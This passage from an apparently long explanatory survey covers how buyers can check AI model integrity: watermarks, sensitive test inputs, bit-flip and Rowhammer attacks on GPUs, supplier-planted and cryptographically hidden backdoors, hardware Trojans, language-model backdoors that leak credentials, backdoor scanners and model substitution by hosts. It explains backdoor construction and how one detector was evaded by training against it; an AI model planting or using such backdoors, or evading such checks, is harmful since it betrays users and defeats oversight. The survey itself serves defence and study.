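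A fragile watermark is designed to break when someone changes a model's weights, unlike an ownership watermark, which is meant to survive changes. *DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) uses one to store a message inside the model, such as the vendor's name and details of the training data. The message ends with its own hash, so the buyer can check the message without a separate copy.

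To embed the message, the program first uses a secret key to shuffle all the weights into blocks of up to 2,048. It then applies a Walsh-Hadamard transform, which replaces each block with sums that combine all its weights using different plus and minus signs. With four weights, (5, 3, 2, 6), the sums are:

5 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 16
5 − 3 + 2 − 6 = −2
5 + 3 − 2 − 6 = 0
5 − 3 − 2 + 6 = 6

If someone changes the 3 to a 4, the sums become 17, −3, 1 and 5. All four were even and are now odd, so a bit hidden in the last binary digit of any sum is now wrong. The program can therefore detect changes to any weight by hiding bits in only a few sums.

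In practice, the sums are not whole numbers, so the program multiplies them by a power of ten and rounds them. It hides message bits in about 1% of the sums, using the key to choose which sums and which of their last four binary digits to use. It then reverses the rescaling, the transform and the shuffling to get a working model. To check the model, the buyer repeats the shuffling, the transform and the rescaling with the same key, reads the message and compares it with its hash.

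| Change to the model | Hidden bits that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Face recogniser, one batch of backdoor training | 48.9% |
| Film-review classifier, one batch of backdoor training | 28.2% |
| Traffic-sign classifier, 512 weights for "Stop" set to zero | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, noise added to 0.00001% of the weights | 0.0099% |

The watermark did not change the models' accuracy. It also detected the attack on the face recogniser while the backdoor's trigger still succeeded on only 1.5% of pictures.

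ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the last row represents a change to roughly one weight. That change corrupted about 11 of some 110,000 hidden bits. This fits the design, because a block of 2,048 weights holds about 20 hidden bits and a random change should flip half of them. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with most weights in such a network. Sufficiently small changes must be lost in the rounding, though an ordinary hash would detect them.

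Another weakness is that the same key is used to read and write the message. An attacker who steals the key from the buyer's computer can alter the model and embed the message again. A signature avoids this because the buyer needs only a public key to check it.

DeepiSign-G permanently overwrites the digits that hold its message. A reversible watermark can be removed to restore the original weights exactly. Guan, Feng and colleagues (2020) introduced one in *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, using a method called histogram shifting. Suppose a few weights, written as whole numbers, are 3, 5, 3, 2, 4, 3. The owner picks the most common value, 3, and adds 1 to everything above it, which leaves no 4s:

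3, 6, 3, 2, 5, 3

The owner then hides one bit in each 3, leaving it alone for a 0 and raising it to 4 for a 1. Hiding the bits 1, 0, 1 gives:

4, 6, 3, 2, 5, 4

The buyer reads the 4s and 3s in sequence, which gives 1, 0, 1. Changing the 4s back to 3s and subtracting 1 from every number larger than 4 restores the original list. If the hidden message contains a hash of the original weights, the buyer can compare it with a hash of the restored weights. The owner must sign the hidden hash or protect it with a secret key. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the model and embed a new hash. In Guan, Feng and colleagues' tests, embedding the message changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

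### Test inputs for a model on someone else's server

A buyer who can only query a model cannot hash its weights, but can check whether its answers have changed. Most ordinary inputs are poor tests because a slightly altered model still answers them correctly. Inputs close to a decision boundary, where the classifier scores two labels almost equally, are much more likely to get a different answer.

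In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) made such inputs by altering pictures of handwritten digits just enough to change the model's label. They also tried pictures of random black and white dots. An attacker tries to preserve the model's answers to normal pictures but has no reason to do so for random dots.

If each test input has a probability p of revealing a change, and the inputs work independently, the probability that at least one of s inputs reveals it is

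c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ

To be 99% confident of detecting a change, the buyer needs seven test inputs if each has a 50% chance of revealing it, but 459 if each has a 1% chance. In Le Merrer and Trédan's test of a digit classifier, adding a backdoor changed the labels of about 5% of ordinary test pictures and 46% of random dot patterns. Testing ten ordinary pictures would therefore detect the backdoor about 42% of the time, while testing ten dot patterns would detect it about 99.8% of the time.

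Very small changes still went undetected. Setting all weights below 0.004 to zero changed the model's accuracy slightly but did not change the label of any of the 100 test inputs. With a limit of 0.003, the accuracy on all 10,000 test pictures did not change either.

Another method searches directly for inputs that make the answer depend strongly on the weights. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, call these sensitive samples. For a model f with weights W, they look for an input x that maximises

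S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

The derivative measures how much a slight change to each weight would change each output, and S adds up the squares of these effects. The search starts from an ordinary picture v₀ and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase S. The pixels must keep valid values, and the adjusted picture x must stay close to the original, ‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε, so that the operator does not recognise it as a test.

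In the two-neuron network from the first section, the choice of input can determine whether a changed weight affects the output. For the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons have the values 3 and 6. These are the derivatives of the output with respect to the two output weights, so those weights contribute 3² + 6² = 45 to S. For (0, 2), the hidden values are 3 and 0, so the contribution is 9. If someone raises the second output weight from 2 to 2.1, the output for (2, 1) changes from 25 to 25.6, while the output for (0, 2) stays at 13.

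If an input doesn't activate a neuron, it can't reveal a change to that neuron's outgoing weights. He and colleagues therefore generated 500 sensitive samples and picked a small set that together activated as many neurons as possible. They counted a change as detected if the model's top label differed for at least one sample in the set. The table gives the percentage of tests that missed the change.

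| Change | Missed with 1 sample | Missed with 3 samples | Missed with 8 samples | Ordinary pictures needed to miss only 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 38 |
| "Stop" signs given any wrong label | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 166 |
| "Stop" signs read as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 155 |
| Model compressed to a quarter of its size | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% | 252 |

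The compressed model was the hardest to detect because its maker had retrained it to preserve its answers. The paper's figures for this model conflict. Its table lists a miss rate well below 1 in 1,000 with eight samples, but elsewhere the paper reports that 18 samples were needed to reach 1 in 1,000.

More detailed answers make the test stronger. When the face recogniser returned probabilities to two decimal places, a single sample detected the backdoor every time. He and colleagues designed their samples to detect changes in the last layer, which all the attacks they studied affected. They guarantee no false alarms only if the unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same input, so the guarantee doesn't cover a chatbot that picks its words partly at random.

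An operator who recognises the test inputs can train the altered model to answer them correctly. To prevent this, *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) uses each input only once per user. A separate network that compresses and reconstructs pictures produces many natural-looking variations near the model's decision boundary, which cut the time to produce the test samples from 300 seconds to one. A trusted outside server stores the samples with the correct answers. The tests detected every change with fewer than ten queries, but an operator who kept the unaltered model could still switch to it whenever they suspected a test.

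### Flipped bits in memory

A weight can change after the computer has loaded it. A 32-bit number uses one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction F between 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers, its size is

2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + F)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. Flipping the exponent's top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. It would dominate a sum with thousands of ordinary weights. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 by about 0.00000006.

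Flipping a bit in a quantized weight does limited damage because the flip cannot make the weight very large. Attackers can compensate by carefully choosing which bits to flip. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) used the network's gradients to search for the most harmful bits in a quantized ResNet-18. Flipping 13 bits out of 93 million reduced the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point.

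Software can sometimes flip bits in memory it has no permission to change. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory cells so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar extended this attack to NVIDIA graphics processors and flipped eight bits on an A6000, a professional card with GDDR6 memory. The attacker shared the card with the victim but needed no access to the victim's model. Flipping one bit in the exponent of a 16-bit weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

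*GPUBreach* (2026), from the same group at the University of Toronto, used bit flips to change the card's page tables, which record where each program's data is and which programs may use it. The attacker could then read and write other users' data on the card, including any model weight. By also exploiting flaws in NVIDIA's driver, the attacker gained full control of the host computer.

The main defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data. For example, four data bits can have three check bits. The first covers data bits 1, 2 and 4, the second covers 1, 3 and 4, and the third covers 2, 3 and 4. If data bit 3 flips, the second and third checks fail but the first passes. No other single flip causes that pattern, so the memory can correct bit 3. A further check bit covering all seven bits lets the memory detect two flips, but not correct them.

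ECC corrects the single flips that GPUHammer produced. On the A6000, it slows AI models by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory, and owners have to switch it on. Many consumer cards do not offer it. Three or more flips in the same group of bits can also defeat it, because they may look like a single error and cause ECC to change the wrong bit.

Slalom's check on outsourced multiplications would detect a flipped weight if the flip changed the result. A server can also periodically rehash its weights, but it may give many wrong answers before the next check.

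### Detecting changes through power use

On a small device, a buyer can look for changes to the weights by measuring the chip's power consumption, which thieves also measure to steal weights. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) describes a method that needs neither the weights nor the owner's help. The buyer starts with a model known to be unmodified, runs it 500 times on the same input and records the chip's power use each time. A filter removes most of the noise. The buyer keeps one recording as a template and calculates how closely each of the other 499 correlates with it.

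To check the device later, the buyer makes five new recordings with the same input and correlates them with the template. The Mann-Whitney U-test then ranks the new correlations among the 499 old ones. The method raises an alarm if the new ones rank so low or so high that this would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

Paul and Zuzak tested this on a microcontroller, a simple chip with a processor and memory, running four small networks. They altered the networks by adding backdoors, training on wrong labels, or changing four weights in the last layer with the bit-flip method. They made the bit-flip changes in software instead of disturbing the chip's memory. With five recordings, the method detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 tests of unaltered ones. In a separate test, it detected a single changed bit in an early layer.

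With only three recordings, the test caught between 9% and 27% of the bit-flipped models, depending on the network, and wrongly flagged between 26% and 77% of the unaltered ones. The false alarms are hard to explain, because using fewer recordings should make the test miss more changes without wrongly flagging more models. Something other than the model may have affected the measurements, so the perfect results with five recordings need repeating on other devices. Even if those results hold, 400 tests without a false alarm are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 1%, far above one in 100,000.

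The buyer needs a separate template for each device and a new one after every legitimate update. A failing component or a change in temperature could also cause a false alarm. The method does not work for a rented server unless the cloud company provides detailed power measurements. It also treats the model the vendor delivered as correct, so it would not detect a backdoor that was there from the start.

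## Backdoors planted by a supplier of models, training or chips

If someone at the X-ray firm plants a backdoor before the firm signs the model, all of the hospital's integrity checks will pass, because the backdoored model is the one the firm released.

A supplier can plant a backdoor by changing very few of a model's weights. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, altered about 0.0002% of the 2.8 billion weights in the language model Phi-2. This took under six minutes and made the model output a chosen word after a trigger. On each of eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's.

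### A malicious training service

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first demonstrated the danger of paying someone else to train a network. In the paper's scenario, a customer sends a training service labelled pictures and an architecture, and accepts the finished network if it does well on pictures the service has never seen. The service secretly copies some of the training pictures, adds a trigger and a wrong label to each copy, and includes the copies in the training data.

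They tried this on a network that finds US road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
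| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

In BadNets, a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign made the backdoored network classify it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean images looked normal, but in the version triggered by a bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points. A customer with a backdoor-free network for comparison might have noticed that drop, but customers who outsource training usually don't have such a network.

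The backdoor partly survived retraining. After Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. When they multiplied the incoming weights of the neurons that responded only to the sticker by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on clean signs.

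### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An inspector could look for those dedicated neurons. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can sometimes leave no usable trace. In their definition, the supplier keeps a secret key that can turn any input into a very similar one that the model labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the model from an honestly trained one. They consider buyers who can only query the model separately from buyers who hold its weights.

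If the buyer can only query the model, the supplier can hide a digital signature check in any classifier. In an X-ray, for example, the last binary digit of each pixel can carry a signature without visibly changing the picture. The model treats part of the picture as a message, checks whether the hidden digits are a valid signature for it, and overrides the diagnosis if they are. Only the supplier can sign, so the buyer could send queries for years without finding a picture that triggers the override, and seeing one such picture doesn't help anyone make another.

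This requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even a buyer with the weights could not construct a picture that triggers the backdoor. But the buyer could notice the signature check in the model, which the basic design does not hide.

Hiding a backdoor from a buyer who holds the weights is harder, and the 2022 proofs cover only certain simple networks. One kind, called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer of cosines:

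h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the lists gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest one picks a secret list s and draws lists gᵢ that look random but make gᵢ · s close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign.

Suppose s is (0.1, 0) and the two lists are (5, 2) and (15, −3). Their products with s are 0.5 and 1.5. If the weighted cosines for some input add up to 0.4, adding s to the input changes the sum to −0.4 and flips the label. The pattern is easy to spot in this small example, but with many inputs and small random errors, finding it is as hard as a continuous version of learning with errors, the lattice problem that ArrowCloak's designers wrongly claimed to rely on. The supplier needs to rig only the random numbers, and can use the buyer's own data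 and the agreed training program. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract to get s.

A similar construction works for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. It relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements.

These results concern a supplier who constructs the weights or rigs the random numbers, so they don't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned training data would usually leave detectable traces. Most modern networks train every layer after random initialization, and the paper leaves open whether a backdoor hidden in the initialization could survive that training.

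Later work extended the proofs to other models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how to hide a backdoor from a buyer who holds the weights. Seeing triggered inputs also doesn't help outsiders make new ones. The paper assumes an honest supplier would also scramble its networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that makes two programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites two further results, one for pretrained image networks and one for a class of deep networks in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

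Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the signature check for image classifiers. A decoder extracts a message and signature from the last digits of certain pixel values. If the signature is valid, a separate program swaps the top label's score with a wrong label's. Retraining the network does not affect the check, because it runs outside the network. But a buyer who received the whole system could see the extra program, so this version is hidden only from buyers who can do no more than query the system. Ngo and colleagues also use the check as an ownership mark.

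In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on backdoors that suppliers install through false labels. Training that installs a secret rule from labelled examples is also a method for learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training could not have installed it either. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

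In the proof, the defender has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A hospital that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor has no such examples, so the proof doesn't help it find out.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. One method runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the secret change to the input that triggers the backdoor, that change has little effect on the average. But a supplier who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

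Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious model can give the wrong answer for every input near the one the attacker cares about, so averaging the answers for nearby inputs won't correct the error. They propose querying the model on unrelated random inputs instead. They compare this to washing your hands, because it can remove a backdoor without detecting it and does no harm if there is none.

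The introductory example is a program that adds numbers but is wrong for 15% of inputs, chosen at random. To add 38 and 47, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 38 + 20, 47 − 20, and the sum of the two results, 58 + 27 = 85. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

The method works because addition has a known structure that relates the answer to one question to the answers to others. The proofs cover tasks in which the right answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and some yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees. The method needs only queries and assumes nothing about the supplier's honesty. Nobody knows such a formula for reading chest X-rays, so the hospital can't yet use the method.

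### HAMLOCK

A supplier can also split a backdoor between the model and the chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer of custom chips for devices such as cars and cameras could do this. The manufacturer receives the customer's model, alters up to three of its neurons, and adds two small circuits, known as hardware Trojans, to the chip.

In the simplest version, one neuron in the first layer takes input only from the nine pixels where the trigger will go. Suppose the trigger is a white square, each white pixel counts as 1, the neuron's nine weights are all 1, and its bias is −8.5. The trigger gives a sum of 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. An ordinary patch with an average brightness of 0.6 gives 5.4 − 8.5 = −3.1. The first Trojan depends only on the sign of this sum.

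When the sign turns positive, the second Trojan adds to the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen label. Adding 10 multiplies the score by 1,024, so a score of 0.5 becomes 512 and exceeds all the others. Without the Trojans, the neuron still responds to the trigger, but the model gives the right answer. A three-neuron version spreads the signal over several layers and acts only when all three values are unusually high.

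On ordinary hardware, the altered image classifiers gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of images with the trigger. On hardware with the Trojans, the one-neuron attack succeeded every time on four image datasets, and the three-neuron attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

According to chip-design software, the Trojans added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. They increased power consumption by less than 0.05% in two designs. In the third, a compact chip for the VGG-16 network, they increased it by 1.14% with one neuron and 3.4% with three.

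Amgain and colleagues compared HAMLOCK with a conventional backdoor called DFBA. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two programs that look for backdoored models, missed both attacks. IBD-PSC and TED, which try to pick out pictures that contain a trigger, had AUC scores of 0.89 to 1.00 on DFBA's pictures but only 0.47 to 0.51 on HAMLOCK's, which is no better than guessing. These two programs examined the model without the chip, so there was no misbehaviour to find.

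Further training did not remove the backdoor either. The one-neuron version still worked every time, even when the defender trained the model on pictures containing the actual trigger. The model already classified those pictures correctly, so there were no errors for training to correct.

Amgain and colleagues did not test any method of inspecting chips. They argue that normal manufacturing differences would hide such small circuits. This argument is less convincing for the design that used 3.4% more power. Attestation would not help, because the chip signs a report about its software, while the Trojans are in its wiring. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia suggests examining finished chips for added circuits and monitoring the model's internal values while it runs. Bhunia also says the team is developing similar attacks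 on language models.

### Detecting backdoors in language models

A backdoored language model can leak a user's data as well as give a wrong label. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that sends the user's credentials to an attacker whenever the system date is in 2026, while its visible reply stays the same. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), triggers in three open models worked over 94% of the time, and the models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%. Ordinary testing would probably miss both backdoors.

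Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It first prompts the model with special tokens from its chat format, which often makes a backdoored model repeat some of the examples used to install the backdoor. It then tests fragments of this text as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

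Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from. Khilar measures how strongly the change in weights acts on each token, and compares the result with those for several clean fine-tuned versions. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger".

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) lists on one page the tokens that the weight changes affect most. Another language model reads the page along with a description of what the supplier was supposed to change. In one case, the backdoor redirected web requests to a different address. The page showed that the new weights favoured "invalid" where web addresses should end in "test", which none of 22 clean versions did.

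| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Tanveer | 4 of 5 | None called backdoored, but all 17 called suspicious |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover backdoors with a fixed output. They include only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft says the scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own, which would leave the scanner without the examples it starts from.

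Bulut's false-alarm rate of 2.2% is the best supported, but even that is high if backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 supplied models had a backdoor, only about one in 27 flagged models would be backdoored. The method also found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that many suppliers deliver in place of a full model. The same reader found 41 of the 48 when it was given the changes the adapters made to the model's predictions on six ordinary tasks. Running the model was therefore more informative here than reading its weights, although Bulut read the weights mainly to avoid depending on test inputs.

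The attackers in all these tests did not try to evade the method. Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty for looking suspicious to the detector. The detector then failed to identify the trigger in any of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Both Khilar and Bulut worked with small models, mostly under a billion weights. Khilar cites TrojAI, a US research programme, which concluded that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large models.

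Backdoors are also hard to define. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* notes that the words "Respond Spanish:" make a language model switch languages, which is harmless but mechanically much like a backdoor. A scanner that looks for any conditional behaviour will find a great deal of it. Bulut's method partly avoids this problem by comparing the change with what the buyer ordered. When the order permitted the redirect, the reader flagged only one of the 47 models.

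### Training records, further training and a second supplier

The hospital could ask the X-ray firm for a record of its training data, software and settings, and an auditor could then search the data for mislabelled pictures. But the firm writes the record, and a dishonest firm would leave the poisoned pictures out.

Repeating the training would test the record, but it takes about as much computation as the original training, and small rounding differences can prevent an exact match. If the listed data contain the poison, the repeat will reproduce the backdoor. Reusing the firm's random numbers would also reproduce any backdoor hidden in them.

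A cryptographic proof could show that the firm ran the agreed program on the agreed data, without anyone repeating the work. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the buyer could supply or several independent servers could generate together. This approach suits a buyer who only rents computing power, but it is much less useful to a hospital that pays the firm to choose the data and the method.

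Further training on clean data costs less but does not reliably remove backdoors, as the Swedish road sign experiment showed. Microsoft notes that Anthropic's earlier experiments with backdoored language models found the same problem with several kinds of safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, but no general guarantee.

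In theory, a supplier can rebuild any network so that further training doesn't change it. But a hospital that tried to adapt such a model to its own X-ray machines would notice that it never improved. A hidden signature check is a more practical threat, because most natural versions of it survive further training while the rest of the model can still learn.

A buyer can check a suspect model against one from a second supplier. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model, possibly from a different family, and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the backdoor. The buyer then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. Across eight backdoored models, the difference on trigger prompts was about 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average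 for ordinary prompts. Prompts on related subjects often stood out too, which could lead a buyer to the trigger. However, the test set included some hand-picked subjects close to the triggers, and the method ranks prompts but doesn't determine whether a model is backdoored.

The hospital could also run X-ray models from two firms on each scan and send the scans they disagree on to a radiologist. An attacker would then need a trigger that worked on both models. If each model were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about one scan in ten, so checking those scans would take up a lot of the radiologist's time.

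The hospital can check for a Trojan in a chip by running the same weights on another manufacturer's hardware and comparing the answers. They should agree almost every time, so a large difference suggests that one of the chips is at fault. The hospital would have to compare answers on real scans as they arrive, because it can't test in advance for a trigger it doesn't know.

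## Checking which model a remote provider is running

A company that runs a model for others can bill for one model and serve a cheaper one, a practice called model substitution. The substitute might be a smaller model, or the right model quantized to fewer bits. The customer sees only the answers, and a language model's answers normally vary from one request to the next, so an unexpected answer is weak evidence of substitution.

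Price competition gives hosts a reason to cut costs. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, lists 15 hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and the cost of a standard task varies among them by up to 10.5 times. Open models are the easiest to check, because anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights and compare the results. An outsider can compare a reseller of a closed model such as GPT-5 only with the owner's service.

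### Differences between hosts of the same model

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 services that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's services failed, while all of Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed. (Liang co-founded Together but did this work at Stanford.) Only two of the nine companies disclosed any changes that could affect the answers.

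Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, tests other companies that host them. It sends each host 4,000 requests and looks at tool calls, the structured commands with which a model asks other software to run a search, for example. One measure is how often the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service:

F1 = 2 × shared calls / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, in November 2025 the model Kimi K2 0905 made 644 tool calls when hosted by Nebius and 1,274 on Moonshot's own service. The F1 score for agreement between the two was 50.6%, which implies that both made a tool call on only about 485 of the same requests. Moonshot's service averaged 84% against itself because the model's choices are partly random, so Moonshot accepted any host that scored above 80%.

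Scores for hosts of the newer Kimi K3 are much closer together. Artificial Analysis runs the published weights on its own servers and gives each host's score as a percentage of that reference score, using tests of tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* (2026) lists 11 hosts with scores from 95% to 101%. Random variation can push a score above 100%, so Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* treats a host as different only if the 95% confidence interval around its score excludes 100%.

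For other models, some hosts still scored far below the reference in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of GLM-5.2 scored at most half the reference result on the hard questions because they cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b completed 22% of the tool-use tasks, compared with 37% for the reference.

### Faults that look like fraud

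A host can run the right weights and still give bad answers. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Moonshot's genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a free program for serving models, and found that fewer than 20% of the expected tool calls worked. vLLM was dropping a setting that marks where the model's reply should begin, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it. After the engineer and Moonshot fixed this and another formatting fault, successful calls rose from 218 to about 1,000.

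These faults affect the interpretation of the November 2025 results, in which four commercial hosts of Kimi K2 0905 produced correctly formatted tool calls only 72% to 73% of the time, while Moonshot's service did so every time. The free programs vLLM and SGLang scored 76% and 73% in the same test, so the four hosts may simply have been using standard software without the extra checks Moonshot adds to its service. Moonshot also competes with these hosts for customers, so its choice of test deserves some caution.

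Wrong settings are another common cause. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd results users reported came from incorrect values for the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Moonshot now rejects those values on its own service and publishes a broader set of tests, which takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each.

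Two hosts running the same model correctly can still give different answers, because their chips may round differently. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by running the Llama models at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged a host only if its answers differed from both.

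Some hosts openly sell an altered model. In results Simon Willison reported in August 2025, most hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored between 80% and 93% on one test, but CompactifAI scored 36.7%. CompactifAI advertises its models as highly compressed, so customers knew they were not buying the original, but the company also claims that compression preserves accuracy.

### Unofficial resellers

The evidence of substitution is stronger for resellers that have no agreement with the model's owner. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services, whose answers had been used in 187 research papers. They tested eight models through three of these resellers with LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. LLMmap relies on fingerprints, like some of the ownership tests described earlier.

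Eleven of the 24 combinations of reseller and model matched something other than the advertised model:

| Closest match | Cases |
|---|---|
| Small model from a different developer, such as GLM-4-9B for GPT-5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek's ordinary chat model instead of its reasoning model | 2 |
| Another version of DeepSeek's chat model | 1 |
| Newer or larger model from the same developer | 4 |

The last group is hard to explain as fraud, because a reseller would gain little by supplying GPT-5 to customers who had paid for GPT-5-mini. LLMmap may have confused closely related models. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested it on models they ran themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the correctly labelled ones. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, but the test covered only three advertised models.

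A fingerprint match does not guarantee good service. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, yet through them it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. The resellers may have been using the right model with bad settings, but the scores do not show the cause.

A model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B score almost the same on a set of graduate-level science questions, 44.6% and 42.9%, so a customer who used only that test would probably miss the swap. Their scores differ more on competition mathematics, at 14.4% and 3.3%.

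### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues' test compares whole answers, so it doesn't need questions with a known right answer. The customer sends the same prompts with the same settings many times to the provider and to a reference copy of the model. If both run the same model, an answer from the provider and one from the reference copy should be about as similar as two answers from the same source.

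The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

D = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

This estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, the square of a distance between two distributions. The estimate is zero on average if the distributions are the same.

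Suppose a hospital uses a language model to produce two-word summaries of X-ray reports. In four runs on one report, the reference copy outputs "lungs clear" three times and "lungs normal" once. The provider's model outputs "chest normal" all four times.

Among the six pairs of reference answers, three share both words and three share one, an average of 1.5. The provider's answers always share both words, so their average is 2. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each source, only the four that include "lungs normal" share a word, an average of 0.25. This gives

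D = 1.5 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3

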